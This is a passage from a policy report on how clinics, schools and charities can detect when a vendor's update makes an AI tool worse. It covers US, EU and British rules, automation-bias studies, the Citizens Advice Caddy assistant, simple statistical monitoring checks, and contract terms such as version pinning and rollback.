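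The AI provisions were a small part of a large rule. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that HTI-5 cuts 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises another seven. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) describes the final rule as significantly scaled back from the proposal. ONC kept requirements on privacy, security and usability, but still removed the model cards.

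The government had three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, aims more broadly to make certification cheaper so that more vendors can compete. That could help small hospitals, which often have few affordable EHRs to choose from.

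The first reason is plausible. A doctor with a very sick patient is unlikely to read about a model's training data before answering an alert. But Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the change, and that some said the people who really needed the cards worked in governance, procurement and patient safety. These staff could read a card before the hospital switched a model on and later compare the vendor's figures with the model's performance. A card that a purchasing committee read once a year could affect thousands of patients, but counting how often clinicians opened the cards during care misses most of that use.

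Data on how committees used the cards would do more to settle the argument than data on their use at the bedside. Some hospitals couldn't say in the 2024 survey whether anyone had tested their models, so they might not have used the cards well. But that survey took place before the requirement began, and two years was a short trial for committees that many hospitals had just set up.

The second reason, cost, is hard to judge from HHS's estimate that the rule will save $1.55 billion. That figure is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, with later years counting for less. It covers all the removed and revised criteria, so the saving from the model cards alone must be smaller. The estimate concerns vendors' costs and leaves out what hospitals will spend to obtain the same facts themselves, or what they will lose if they go without.

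The third reason is the weakest for models in an EHR. The FDA doesn't review many of them, either because they qualify for the decision-support exemption or because their vendors never applied. The main federal protection left for those models is the nondiscrimination rule, which has a narrower purpose. It requires health organizations that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A sepsis model could get equally worse for every group of patients without violating the rule.

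That rule also puts the duty on the clinic. Under HTI-1, a vendor had to state whether its model used certain demographic data, which a clinic needs to know to comply. From December 28, the clinic will still have the duty, but the certification program will no longer require the vendor to supply this information. A large health system can probably require it by contract, while a two-doctor practice can at least ask for it.

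Nonalgorithmic concludes that no federal rule now requires developers to monitor how a deployed predictive tool performs. This is too sweeping, since makers of FDA-regulated devices must still handle complaints and report serious harm. But it will be roughly right for other models in certified EHRs once ONC's HTI-5 rule takes effect. ONC's page on the change, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, presents it as a way to reduce the burden on developers. The change doesn't forbid voluntary disclosure, and vendors may continue to monitor their models and publish model cards because customers want them.

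The essay contrasts HTI-5 with a federal program that does check its AI vendors. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments before patients receive them. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit show that Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors within the first three months. The problems included late decisions and denials that appeared to be wrong. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%.

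The AI was not necessarily wrong in all 22 cases, because a program may deliberately pass uncertain requests to people. The example also doesn't involve an update. But Medicare could find these problems because it had records of what the software decided and what clinicians decided afterwards, and it had enough power over the vendors to demand changes. Few small organizations have both such records and such power.

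### Surveillance of medical devices in Europe

European device law comes closer to covering gradual decline. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, an independent body must usually assess software before sale if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The regulation has no broad exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a professional can review, so a model that the FDA does not regulate may be a regulated device in Germany or France.

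The maker must then follow a written plan to gather data on the device's performance throughout its life. For devices above the lowest risk class, it must summarize its findings in a safety report every one or two years, depending on the class. It must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious public health threat.

The regulation's definition of an incident includes "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device. Makers also have to tell the authorities if minor incidents become significantly more frequent or severe in a way that could change the balance of benefit and risk, even if no single case was serious. This trend reporting is much better suited to a model that misses slightly more patients each year. But if hospitals never compare alerts with later diagnoses, the maker may have no increase to report.

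Great Britain introduced similar rules on June 16, 2025. Makers of medical devices must have a surveillance plan, report most serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30, and report significant trends. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. British clinics can report suspected problems with software to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. Patients can also use the scheme, and they may notice a bad result that the clinic has missed.

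### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI, including some tools that no product regulator covered before. In education, this includes AI that decides school admissions, evaluates learning outcomes, determines what level of education a student should receive, or monitors tests for cheating. AI in medical devices that need independent assessment is also high-risk. A housing charity's assistant generally isn't, unless it helps a public body decide who gets benefits or essential services.

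Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026 or August 2027, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The table shows the dates that matter most to clinics, schools and charities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Ban on AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons |
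| August 2, 2026 | Duty to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in education and other listed areas |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

Before selling a high-risk system, the maker (the "provider" in the Act) has to test it, manage its risks, document how it works and write instructions for users. After the sale, the maker has to monitor the system's performance for as long as it is in use and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, an arrangement that resembles a PCCP. The maker has to describe these planned changes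 in the instructions for users.

If a system retrains automatically and its biased outputs could influence its later inputs, the Act also requires the maker to eliminate that risk or reduce it as far as possible. A sepsis alert could create such a loop by changing which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. How the maker should show it has dealt with the problem will depend on technical standards, and no simple method reliably fixes it.

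An update can determine whether the high-risk rules apply to a system. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A school could therefore have two similar grading tools in 2028, one covered by the rules because its vendor had redesigned it and the other still exempt. This gives some vendors a reason to avoid major updates or to describe them as minor.

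### What the Act asks of a school

Under the Act, an organization that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer" and has duties of its own. A school with an AI grading tool will have to follow the maker's instructions and choose people with the training and authority to oversee the tool. If the school controls the tool's input data, it will have to make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. The school will also have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell students when the tool makes or helps make decisions about them.

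The school also has to monitor the tool as the instructions describe and tell the maker about relevant problems. If the tool may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the school must stop using it and tell the maker and the authorities. A public school has to assess the tool's effect on people's rights before first using it, and update that assessment when the facts change. If an update turned a tool that suggests grades into one that assigns them, the old assessment would be out of date.

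The Act doesn't require the school to calculate AUROC or run its own validation study. The school's duties will depend heavily on the instructions. A small school could manage if they advise teachers to compare 20 of the system's grades with their own each month, but if they only advise users to "monitor outputs for accuracy", the school may formally comply without finding any errors.

A school can also take on the maker's much heavier duties by accident. If it grades exams with a general chatbot that isn't high-risk, it may change the chatbot's intended purpose so much that the law treats the school as the provider. The company behind the chatbot never tested it for grading, so the school would have to do that testing and document it, which almost no school could do alone.

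The invented chatbot that comments on students' essays is harder to classify. It might fall outside the high-risk category if its comments only help students revise a draft, but it probably falls inside if a teacher uses them to judge what students have learned and decide what to teach next. A vendor could change the classification by adding a suggested grade to each comment. The school should therefore check a new feature against the Act's list even if it seems minor.

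### England's product standards for schools

England has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in January 2025 its Department for Education published standards for generative AI products in schools, and it expanded them a year later. The standards cover filters for harmful content, monitoring of what students type, privacy, security, and how vendors design and test their products. They call for enough testing of new versions or models before release, so they address updates more directly than most American school policies do.

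The standards are not legally binding on vendors. They influence vendors mostly through schools, which can refuse products that don't meet them and must consider filtering and monitoring as part of their safeguarding duties. Testing a new version for safety doesn't show whether students learn as much from it as from the old one. The expanded standards address some harms beyond offensive content, such as products that do too much of a student's thinking, but a chatbot could meet them and still give kinder, less useful comments than it did last term.

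### Who must watch what

The table summarizes the legal requirements for the tools discussed above. It leaves out privacy law and the ordinary duty of care that clinicians and teachers owe to the people they serve.

| Tool | What the maker or vendor must watch | What the organization using it must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device, United States | Complaints, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. Any change under a PCCP must meet the plan's limits | Hospitals and similar facilities must report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors' offices are exempt |
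| Other predictive model in a certified EHR, United States, through December 27, 2026 | The model's risks, and whether its source attributes are up to date | Whether the model could discriminate, if the organization takes federal money |
| The same model from December 28, 2026 | Nothing specific to predictive models under the certification program | Same as above |
| School or charity chatbot, United States | Whether its advertising is truthful. No general federal duty to monitor the quality of answers | No general federal duty to test answers |
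| Medical device, EU | Performance throughout the device's life, serious incidents, and trends in minor ones | Reporting duties vary by country. The AI Act adds duties for users of high-risk devices from August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk school tool, EU, from December 2, 2027 | Performance throughout the system's life, and serious incidents | How the tool works in practice, following the instructions, and any serious risks or incidents |
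| Other school or charity chatbot, EU | Whether people can tell they are dealing with AI | No general duty under the AI Act to test answers |
| Medical device, Great Britain | Performance, serious incidents and trends | Clinics can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme |
| Generative AI product for schools, England | Safety of new versions before release, under standards that don't bind vendors | Filtering and monitoring, as part of safeguarding |

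## Checks an organization can run without machine-learning staff

The law mostly leaves clinics, schools and charities to work out for themselves whether an update has made a tool worse, though the EU will require them to follow the maker's instructions. Without programming or access to the model, staff can review each output, rerun a fixed set of test cases, count the outputs, or compare the outputs with what later happened to people. All four checks take time, and each misses faults that another would catch.

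### Staff review of each output

One check is to have someone read each output before anyone acts on it, compare it with the patient, the essay or the official guidance, and correct it if necessary. Only this check can stop a single dangerous answer before it does harm. Its weakness is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or the evidence should have led them to reject it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

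*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant trial for charities. The researchers gave 45 multiple-choice questions to each of 125 Los Angeles caseworkers who help people apply for food benefits. A control group answered without help and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had scripted these suggestions to be right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

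Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average. Caseworkers scored 57% with chatbots that were 53–73% accurate and 76% with those that were 96–100% accurate. But on the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, which the control group got right 38% of the time, seeing the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On easy questions it cut accuracy by about two-thirds, although there were only four such questions.

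The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. If an update turned one of the best chatbots into one of the worst, the caseworkers' own accuracy might fall from 76% to 57% without anyone noticing. However, nobody in the trial had their chatbot replaced partway through, and a sudden change may be easier to spot than steady poor quality.

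The trial probably understates what careful reviewers can do. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. With or without a suggestion, the caseworkers typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question, which is too little time to check an answer.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice was wrong in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so part of that difference may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice.

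*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects better. In this study, 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammogram study in which experience gave only partial protection. Wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

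Other evidence is more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which child protection workers got an algorithm's advice on which cases to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the researchers calculated that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

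Review seems to work best when the reviewer has knowledge or evidence that did not come from the tool. Clinicians who review a note were in the room and remember what the patient said, whereas many of the caseworkers did not know the rule. A discussion of AI in legal services published by the British Socio-Legal Studies Association similarly argues that review means little unless the reviewer can see enough and has the authority to act. For a dose, a deadline or a sum of money, the reviewer should open the source and find the relevant sentence before accepting the answer. Omissions are still hard to catch because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

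*For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, 100 outputs a week would take 7.5 hours, which many charities can't spare. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a member survey from that year in which 51% of responding advice organizations had turned clients away in the past year because they lacked capacity.

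An organization can save work by carefully reviewing only a sample of outputs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes with a form covering four problems: wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Reviewing a sample misses most bad outputs, but it gives staff an error rate they can compare before and after an update.

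### How Citizens Advice supervises Caddy

Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of British charities that helps people with benefits, debt, housing and other problems. Clients do not interact with it directly. A group of local branches in Greater Manchester built Caddy and then developed it further with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a British government team.

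Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process. An adviser types a question about a client's problem, and Caddy drafts an answer with links, using only the government's website and Citizens Advice's knowledge base. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any corrections or context, and presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer and explains it to the client.

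Citizens Advice tested Caddy for four to six weeks in six local offices. Supervisors approved 80% of the answers, and the wait for a response fell from 10 minutes to 4. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that the results came from more than 1,000 calls. Advisers who had Caddy were more than twice as likely as those in a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

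These results are promising, but they don't establish how accurate Caddy is. The 80% is an approval rate. Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers, but supervisors could have approved some wrong ones, especially if they were busy. The advisers' confidence is also weak evidence, given how badly the Los Angeles caseworkers judged their chatbots. DSIT's *Caddy*, a summary from Britain's technology department, calls the test a randomized controlled trial and says advisers with Caddy were more likely to resolve clients' issues. It doesn't mention that the advisers reported this themselves. No fuller evaluation seems to be public. An organization could measure accuracy by having a second expert check a random sample of approved answers without seeing the supervisor's decision.

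Some rejected answers came from vague questions, and others from gaps in the two websites. Supervisors also became a bottleneck, so the team began to explore letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves. It also wanted to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without further review. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice, answering questions in SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), called the supervisor's role a crucial safeguard but said that the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct. (SCVO is the membership body for Scottish charities.)

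An answer that supervisors have approved 50 times can become wrong when a benefit rule changes. A bank of vetted answers would need an expiry date on each answer and someone to recheck it after every relevant change. Letting advisers approve Caddy's answers to their own questions carries a different risk, because the adviser who asks often doesn't know the answer.

### A fixed test set

A fixed test set is a set of cases with known right answers that an organization keeps unchanged and reruns after every update. A charity can keep 50 questions in a spreadsheet, each with the right answer, its source and the date someone last checked it. A staff member asks the tool each question in a new conversation and marks the answer. At two minutes a question, this takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Writing the set might take two working days, including time for a colleague to check the answers.

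If an update spoils a share f of the tool's answers, a test of n questions drawn at random from what people ask has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of missing the fault. A 50-question test has an 8% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of answers (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08) and a 61% chance of missing one that affects 1% (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61).

| Questions in the set | Chance of missing a fault in 10% of answers | In 5% | In 1% |
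|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

Few small organizations could mark 300 answers after every update, but they can do better than choosing questions at random. Suppose 5% of tenants' questions are about eviction, and an obsolete page makes a fifth of the answers to them wrong. The fault affects only 1% of all answers, so a random set of 50 questions would probably miss it. A set with ten questions on eviction would miss it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A charity should therefore write more questions on subjects where a wrong answer could lead someone to lose a home or an income, even if those subjects are uncommon.

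Past mistakes are a good source of test questions. Gosciak and colleagues based their 770 questions on official records of errors in food benefit cases, and had two experts confirm each answer independently. A charity could base its own on complaints, corrected letters and questions that new staff often get wrong.

Writing some questions in pairs that differ in one detail also helps. In the food benefit questions, an older client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability could not. A tool that gives both clients the same answer has not applied the condition correctly. Other questions should be as vague as real ones. A few should call for a referral instead of advice, such as a request for diet tips from someone with an eating disorder.

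Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* sorts its 459 questions about food benefits by the stage a person has reached in the process, starting before they apply. A charity that sorts its own test questions this way can see whether an AI answers well about eligibility but badly about reporting a change in working hours. The best model on the benchmark, Claude Opus 5, gets 77% right, so a charity should expect some wrong answers from the start and compare each new score with the previous one.

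Scores from different question sets are hard to compare. The chatbot on which Gosciak and colleagues modeled their trial answered 85% of all the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but between 76% and 82% on the individual sets of 45. Scores can also rise after an update. The accuracy of the British government's chatbot for its website rose from 76% to 90%, partly because of better underlying models, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

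For each test question, staff should list the facts that a correct reply must contain, such as the deadline and whom it applies to, so that a change of wording doesn't count as an error. Because chatbots' answers vary by chance, staff should respond to a wrong answer by asking the same question twice more, and report a fault if at least one of the new answers is also wrong.

A school can save ten essays, with students' names removed, and the chatbot's comments on them. After an update, a colleague has the chatbot comment on the same essays again and hides which comments are old and which are new. Two teachers then agree on the better comment for each essay. If the two versions of the chatbot were equally good, the teachers would prefer the old comments on eight or more essays only about 5% of the time.

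A clinic has fewer options with a predictive score. If its vendor provides a practice copy of the software, staff can enter the same ten invented patients from time to time and see whether their scores change. This test would show that the formula had changed, but not whether the new one is more accurate, and it can't detect drift.

The fixed set of 50 questions still needs updating. When a law or guideline changes, staff should change the expected answer on the day the new rule takes effect. After a real mistake, they should add a question about it. Once a year, they can replace questions that people no longer ask, running the old and new sets on the same version of the tool to keep scores comparable. The vendor should not see the whole set, because if it corrects those 50 answers one by one, the tool can get a perfect score and still be wrong about similar questions.

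### Counting outputs

The easiest check is to count the tool's outputs. Once a week, someone writes down how many alerts it produced or how many patients it put on a list, and compares the number with its normal range. This takes about five minutes if the software displays the number.

If alerts arrive independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation of a weekly count is about the square root of its average. With an average of 20 alerts a week, the usual limits are 20 ± 3√20, or 20 ± 13.4, so any count from 7 to 33 is normal. If nothing has changed, a count will fall outside this range about once in six years.

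Limits this wide catch large changes quickly but moderate ones slowly. If an update doubled the alerts to 40 a week, the first week's count would exceed 33 about 85% of the time. If it halved them to 10, a week's count would fall below 7 about 13% of the time, so the clinic would take about eight weeks on average to detect the change. The clinic whose call list shrank by a third would take nearly a year.

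A clinic can watch weekly counts for sudden failures and four-week totals for smaller changes. The average four-week total is 80, and the normal range is 54 to 106. If the average drops by a third, each four-week total has about an even chance of falling below that range.

The method works only if the tool produces enough outputs. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot at six organizations in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About 65% of the 61 caseworkers with access used the chatbot, asking an average of 14 questions each, which comes to an average of fewer than seven questions a week per organization. The lower limit for an average of 7 is below zero, so even a week with no questions would count as normal. The lower limit is above zero only when the average is above 9.

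Use of that chatbot also fell during the pilot, which would have lowered the counts even if its answers stayed as good. Dividing the counts by the number of users or patients adjusts for this. One very sick patient can set off a dozen alerts, so it is better to count patients than alerts. The average should come from at least 20 weeks of data from before the update. If staff keep adding new weeks to it, a slow decline will gradually shift the average and become harder to detect.

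Where staff already approve answers, they can learn more by counting approvals than by counting answers. If supervisors review 50 answers a week and usually approve 80%, the normal range is 40 ± 3√(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 32 to 48 approvals. If an update lowered the approval rate to 65%, the weekly count would fall below 32 in almost four weeks out of ten. This works only if the supervisors read the answers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients. If a clinic's staff suddenly began sending most drafts unedited, the drafts might have improved, or the staff might have stopped reading them.

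A count can show that something changed, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A tool might flag 20 patients a week both before and after an update, but be right about four of them before and only two after. A good update can also push the count out of range. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, flagged about half as many patients as the first to find the same number of cases. When a count leaves its range, someone should ask the vendor what changed and read the records of the last 20 patients flagged. If the count has dropped, they should also look for patients the tool should have flagged but didn't.

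### Reviewing outcomes

To learn whether a sepsis tool misses more patients than it used to, somebody has to review the records of patients who had sepsis. Each month, a nurse can list all of these patients, find the first alert in each record, and count the patient as caught only if the alert came before treatment began. At ten minutes a record, reviewing 50 patients a year would take a little over eight hours.

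The hospital needs to list its septic patients without relying on the tool's alerts. If it reviews only flagged patients, it can calculate the tool's positive predictive value but can't find the cases the tool missed. Wong and colleagues searched all patients' records for cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition, whether or not there had been an alert. A small hospital could start with the sepsis cases it already reports for federal quality measures, then add patients who died or moved to another hospital while on antibiotics for a suspected infection. It should use the same definition of sepsis every time.

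Even a complete list of septic patients may be too short to show whether an update has made a tool worse. Suppose the tool's sensitivity is 60% and the hospital wants to know if an update has lowered it to 45%. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. Among n septic patients, the share the tool catches varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true sensitivity.

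For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the cutoff has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 60%. For an 80% chance of detection, it has to be 0.842 standard deviations above 45%. Setting the two equal gives:

0.60 − 1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40/n) = 0.45 + 0.842 × √(0.45 × 0.55/n)

√n = (1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.497)/0.15 = 8.16

n ≈ 67

The hospital would therefore wait until it had treated 67 patients with sepsis, and report a problem if the tool had caught 33 or fewer. A hospital with 1,500 encounters a year, 3.3% of them with sepsis, has about 50 cases. Emory, one of the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, had 1,880 cases in two months.

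| Drop in sensitivity | Cases needed after the update | Wait at the small hospital | Wait at Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a known 60% to 45% | 67 | 16 months | 2 days |
| From 60% to 45%, if the 60% comes from an equal number of earlier cases | 136 | 2 years and 9 months | 4 days |
| From a known 60% to 55% | 600 | 12 years | 20 days |

The middle row is more realistic for most hospitals, because few know their tool's sensitivity before an update. The 3.3% may also be too high for a small hospital. At the 1.8% found at MetroHealth in Cleveland, the wait would be two and a half years instead of 16 months. By the time the hospital had its 67 cases, the tool would have missed about ten more patients than the previous version would have, and the vendor might have replaced it again. Pooling cases with other hospitals would shorten the wait.

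Reading the missed cases may still reveal a fault long before a statistical test could. A nurse might find, for example, that the last three missed patients all came from the same ward, or that none had a recorded temperature.

### Whether label-efficient monitoring helps

Some researchers want to replace informal reviews with statistical tests that need fewer labels, meaning cases in which someone has established the right answer. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), Dolin, Li and colleagues argue that current monitoring of clinical AI is manual and sporadic, and that clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after it has done serious harm. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. A formal test has a known risk of false alarms, so a hospital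 or regulator can judge how seriously to take a warning.

In one approach, a hospital first checks whether its patients or data have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's accuracy has dropped by more than an amount chosen in advance. To label fewer cases, the hospital can review the most informative ones, such as those where the model's predictions are least certain. It can also use a substitute label that is easier to get, such as a billing code instead of a doctor's review.

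Selecting which records to review could save a large health system a great deal of work, but a small hospital's problem is that it has too few cases. A nurse can read the records of all 50 of its septic patients in a year, and selection can't add more. Substitute labels do help find missed cases, since the nurse can start with patients who had both a culture and antibiotics instead of reading 1,500 records. But if the hospital reviews mostly uncertain cases, it can't simply average the results, and would need a statistician to correct for the selection.

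Checking inputs for drift doesn't require labels, but it does require data from enough patients. At its standard setting, the AEGIS drift detector failed to flag any of the 100-patient batches from another hospital. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on many inputs at once can have little statistical power, and that detecting gradual decline with limited data remains an open problem. Their methods also don't cover language models, so they can't be used on most tools in schools and charities.

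Their suggestion to test as cases arrive, instead of waiting for a fixed number, is more useful at this scale. A standard sequential test would need about 42 cases on average to detect the drop in sensitivity from 60% to 45%, so the small hospital would wait about ten months instead of 16. A much simpler rule is to investigate whenever the tool misses five septic patients in a row. At 60% sensitivity, such a run would occur by chance about once every three years at this hospital. At 45%, it would take about ten months on average. If the tool stopped working altogether, it would take about five weeks.

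### A one-page routine

The table applies the checks to the three invented organizations introduced at the beginning. The clinic's entries are based on an assumed list of 20 patients a week that normally includes about 60% of those who return to hospital. The clinic has to measure that share while nurses are making the calls, because a successful call can keep a patient on the list from returning.

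| | Clinic: list of patients to phone after a hospital stay | School: chatbot that comments on essays | Charity: housing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (write down a name and a deputy) | Quality nurse | Head of English | Senior housing adviser |
| For each output | Nurses can add anyone who worries them to the list | Teachers read the essay themselves before giving a grade | An adviser checks the source of any deadline before a tenant relies on it |
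| Every week | Count the patients on the list. The normal range is 7 to 33 | Read five comments beside the essays | Read ten answers, starting with those on eviction |
| After an update | Ask the vendor what changed, and read the records of 20 patients on the new list | Compare old and new comments on ten saved essays | Rerun the 50 questions |
| Even without a known update | Every month, list all patients who returned to hospital and check whether they had been on the call list. Add up the last four weekly counts | Repeat the comparison at the start of each term | Rerun the 50 questions every month |
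| Switch the tool off if | A count is out of range and nobody can explain it within two working days, or five returning patients in a row were not on the list | Teachers prefer the old comments on at least eight of ten essays, or any comment could seriously harm a student | The tool gives the wrong eviction deadline in two of three tries |
| Until someone fixes it | Phone everyone over 75 and anyone with two hospital stays in the past year | Teachers write the comments | Advisers use the official guidance and ask a supervisor |
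| Rough time | 2 hours a month | 1 hour a month, plus 2 hours for each comparison | 4 hours a month, plus the checks on deadlines |

The monthly and termly checks matter because vendors don't always announce updates. The owner also needs permission to switch the tool off without calling a meeting. The rules require less evidence than a scientific study would, because at these three organizations a false alarm only means going back to the old way of working for a few days. A hospital should be slower to switch off a sepsis alert that still catches some patients, unless staff can start screening for sepsis by hand the same day.

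The owner should practice switching the tool off once, before it is urgent.

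## Contract terms and monitoring shared among organizations

Checks like these work better if staff know that an update is coming and can go back to the old version. A contract can oblige the vendor to give notice and keep the old version available. Even then, a small hospital has too few septic patients to measure a moderate drop in sensitivity within a year. Hospitals that pool their cases can detect the drop within weeks, provided the update has harmed all of them.

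### Terms to ask for

The table gives sample wording for seven terms. The periods are suggestions, and a lawyer should check the final text.

| Term | What the contract could require | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before updates | 30 days' written notice to two named people. For urgent safety fixes, notice within one working day | The clinic's call list shrinks over a weekend and nobody knows why |
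| Readable change log | A dated list, in plain language, of each change and its likely effect on users | Answers get worse and nobody can tell which change caused it |
| Version pinning with an end date | The customer may stay on its current version for 90 days after the notice, or until the end of the school term if that is later | The school's chatbot becomes kinder and vaguer in the middle of term |
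| Rollback | For 60 days after an update, the vendor restores the previous version within one working day of a request | A fault appears only after people start using the new version |
| Test results on similar sites | Results for the old and new versions on the same cases, from sites of similar size | An update improves the average across all customers but does worse at small ones |
| Disclosures | The 31 facts about a predictive model that US rules required until this December, at purchase and again with each update | The vendor changes the training data or stops monitoring the model |
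| Right to leave | The customer may cancel after an update it rejects, get a refund for unused months and export its data in a standard format | The customer has to keep paying for a tool that no longer suits it |

The notice clause should cover changes to the model, its written instructions, its alert thresholds and its document collection, as well as changes by the company that supplies the underlying language model. A clause requiring the vendor to get written consent before adding a new kind of AI would have settled the dispute over whether Cass could add generative AI to the eating disorder chatbot Tessa.

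A log entry that lists only "performance improvements" gives the clinic no useful information. A better entry might include test results from 40 sites showing that the new model put 30% fewer patients on the call list and missed slightly more of those who returned to hospital. The nurse who counts the list each week would then know to expect a shorter one.

Pinning a version needs an end date because an old version can be worse than its replacement, as Epic's first sepsis model was. Pinning also ends when the language model's maker withdraws the old version, so the vendor should state how long that version will remain available. A rollback has to restore the old instructions and thresholds along with the model, or the customer will get an untested combination.

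Test results from similar sites matter most to organizations that developers tend to overlook. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how rural communities are underrepresented in the data, design and validation of health AI. If a vendor has no results from small sites, the clinic should learn that before it signs. Any results the vendor does have should include the number of true cases, so that the clinic can tell how precise they are.

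Nonalgorithmic proposes writing the 31 disclosures into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. A small clinic may not have time to read all 31. The most useful are probably who was in the training data, how often the vendor updates the model, and how the vendor checks that the model still works. The clinic should also ask for a weekly count of outputs and permission to share its own test results with other customers, because pooled monitoring depends on both.

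A contract should require the vendor to keep the old service running while the customer moves to a new one. Otherwise a right to leave is of little use, because moving can take a year. North Country Healthcare, a group of 13 rural clinics in northern Arizona, learned that its version of its electronic health record system would lose support in North America. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* reports that the group expected the move to a new system to take a year. Small buyers should also avoid paying years in advance, because a right to a refund does little good if the vendor is bankrupt, as the Los Angeles schools' chatbot supplier was.

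Some public bodies have published model clauses. In the European Union, a procurement network supported by the European Commission offers a full set for high-risk AI and a lighter set for other AI. The clauses turn the AI Act's requirements, such as documentation and human oversight, into contract duties, so a school would probably have to add its own terms on pinning a version and rolling back updates. They don't cover payment or liability, so a buyer has to attach them to an ordinary contract.

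### Whether small buyers can get these terms

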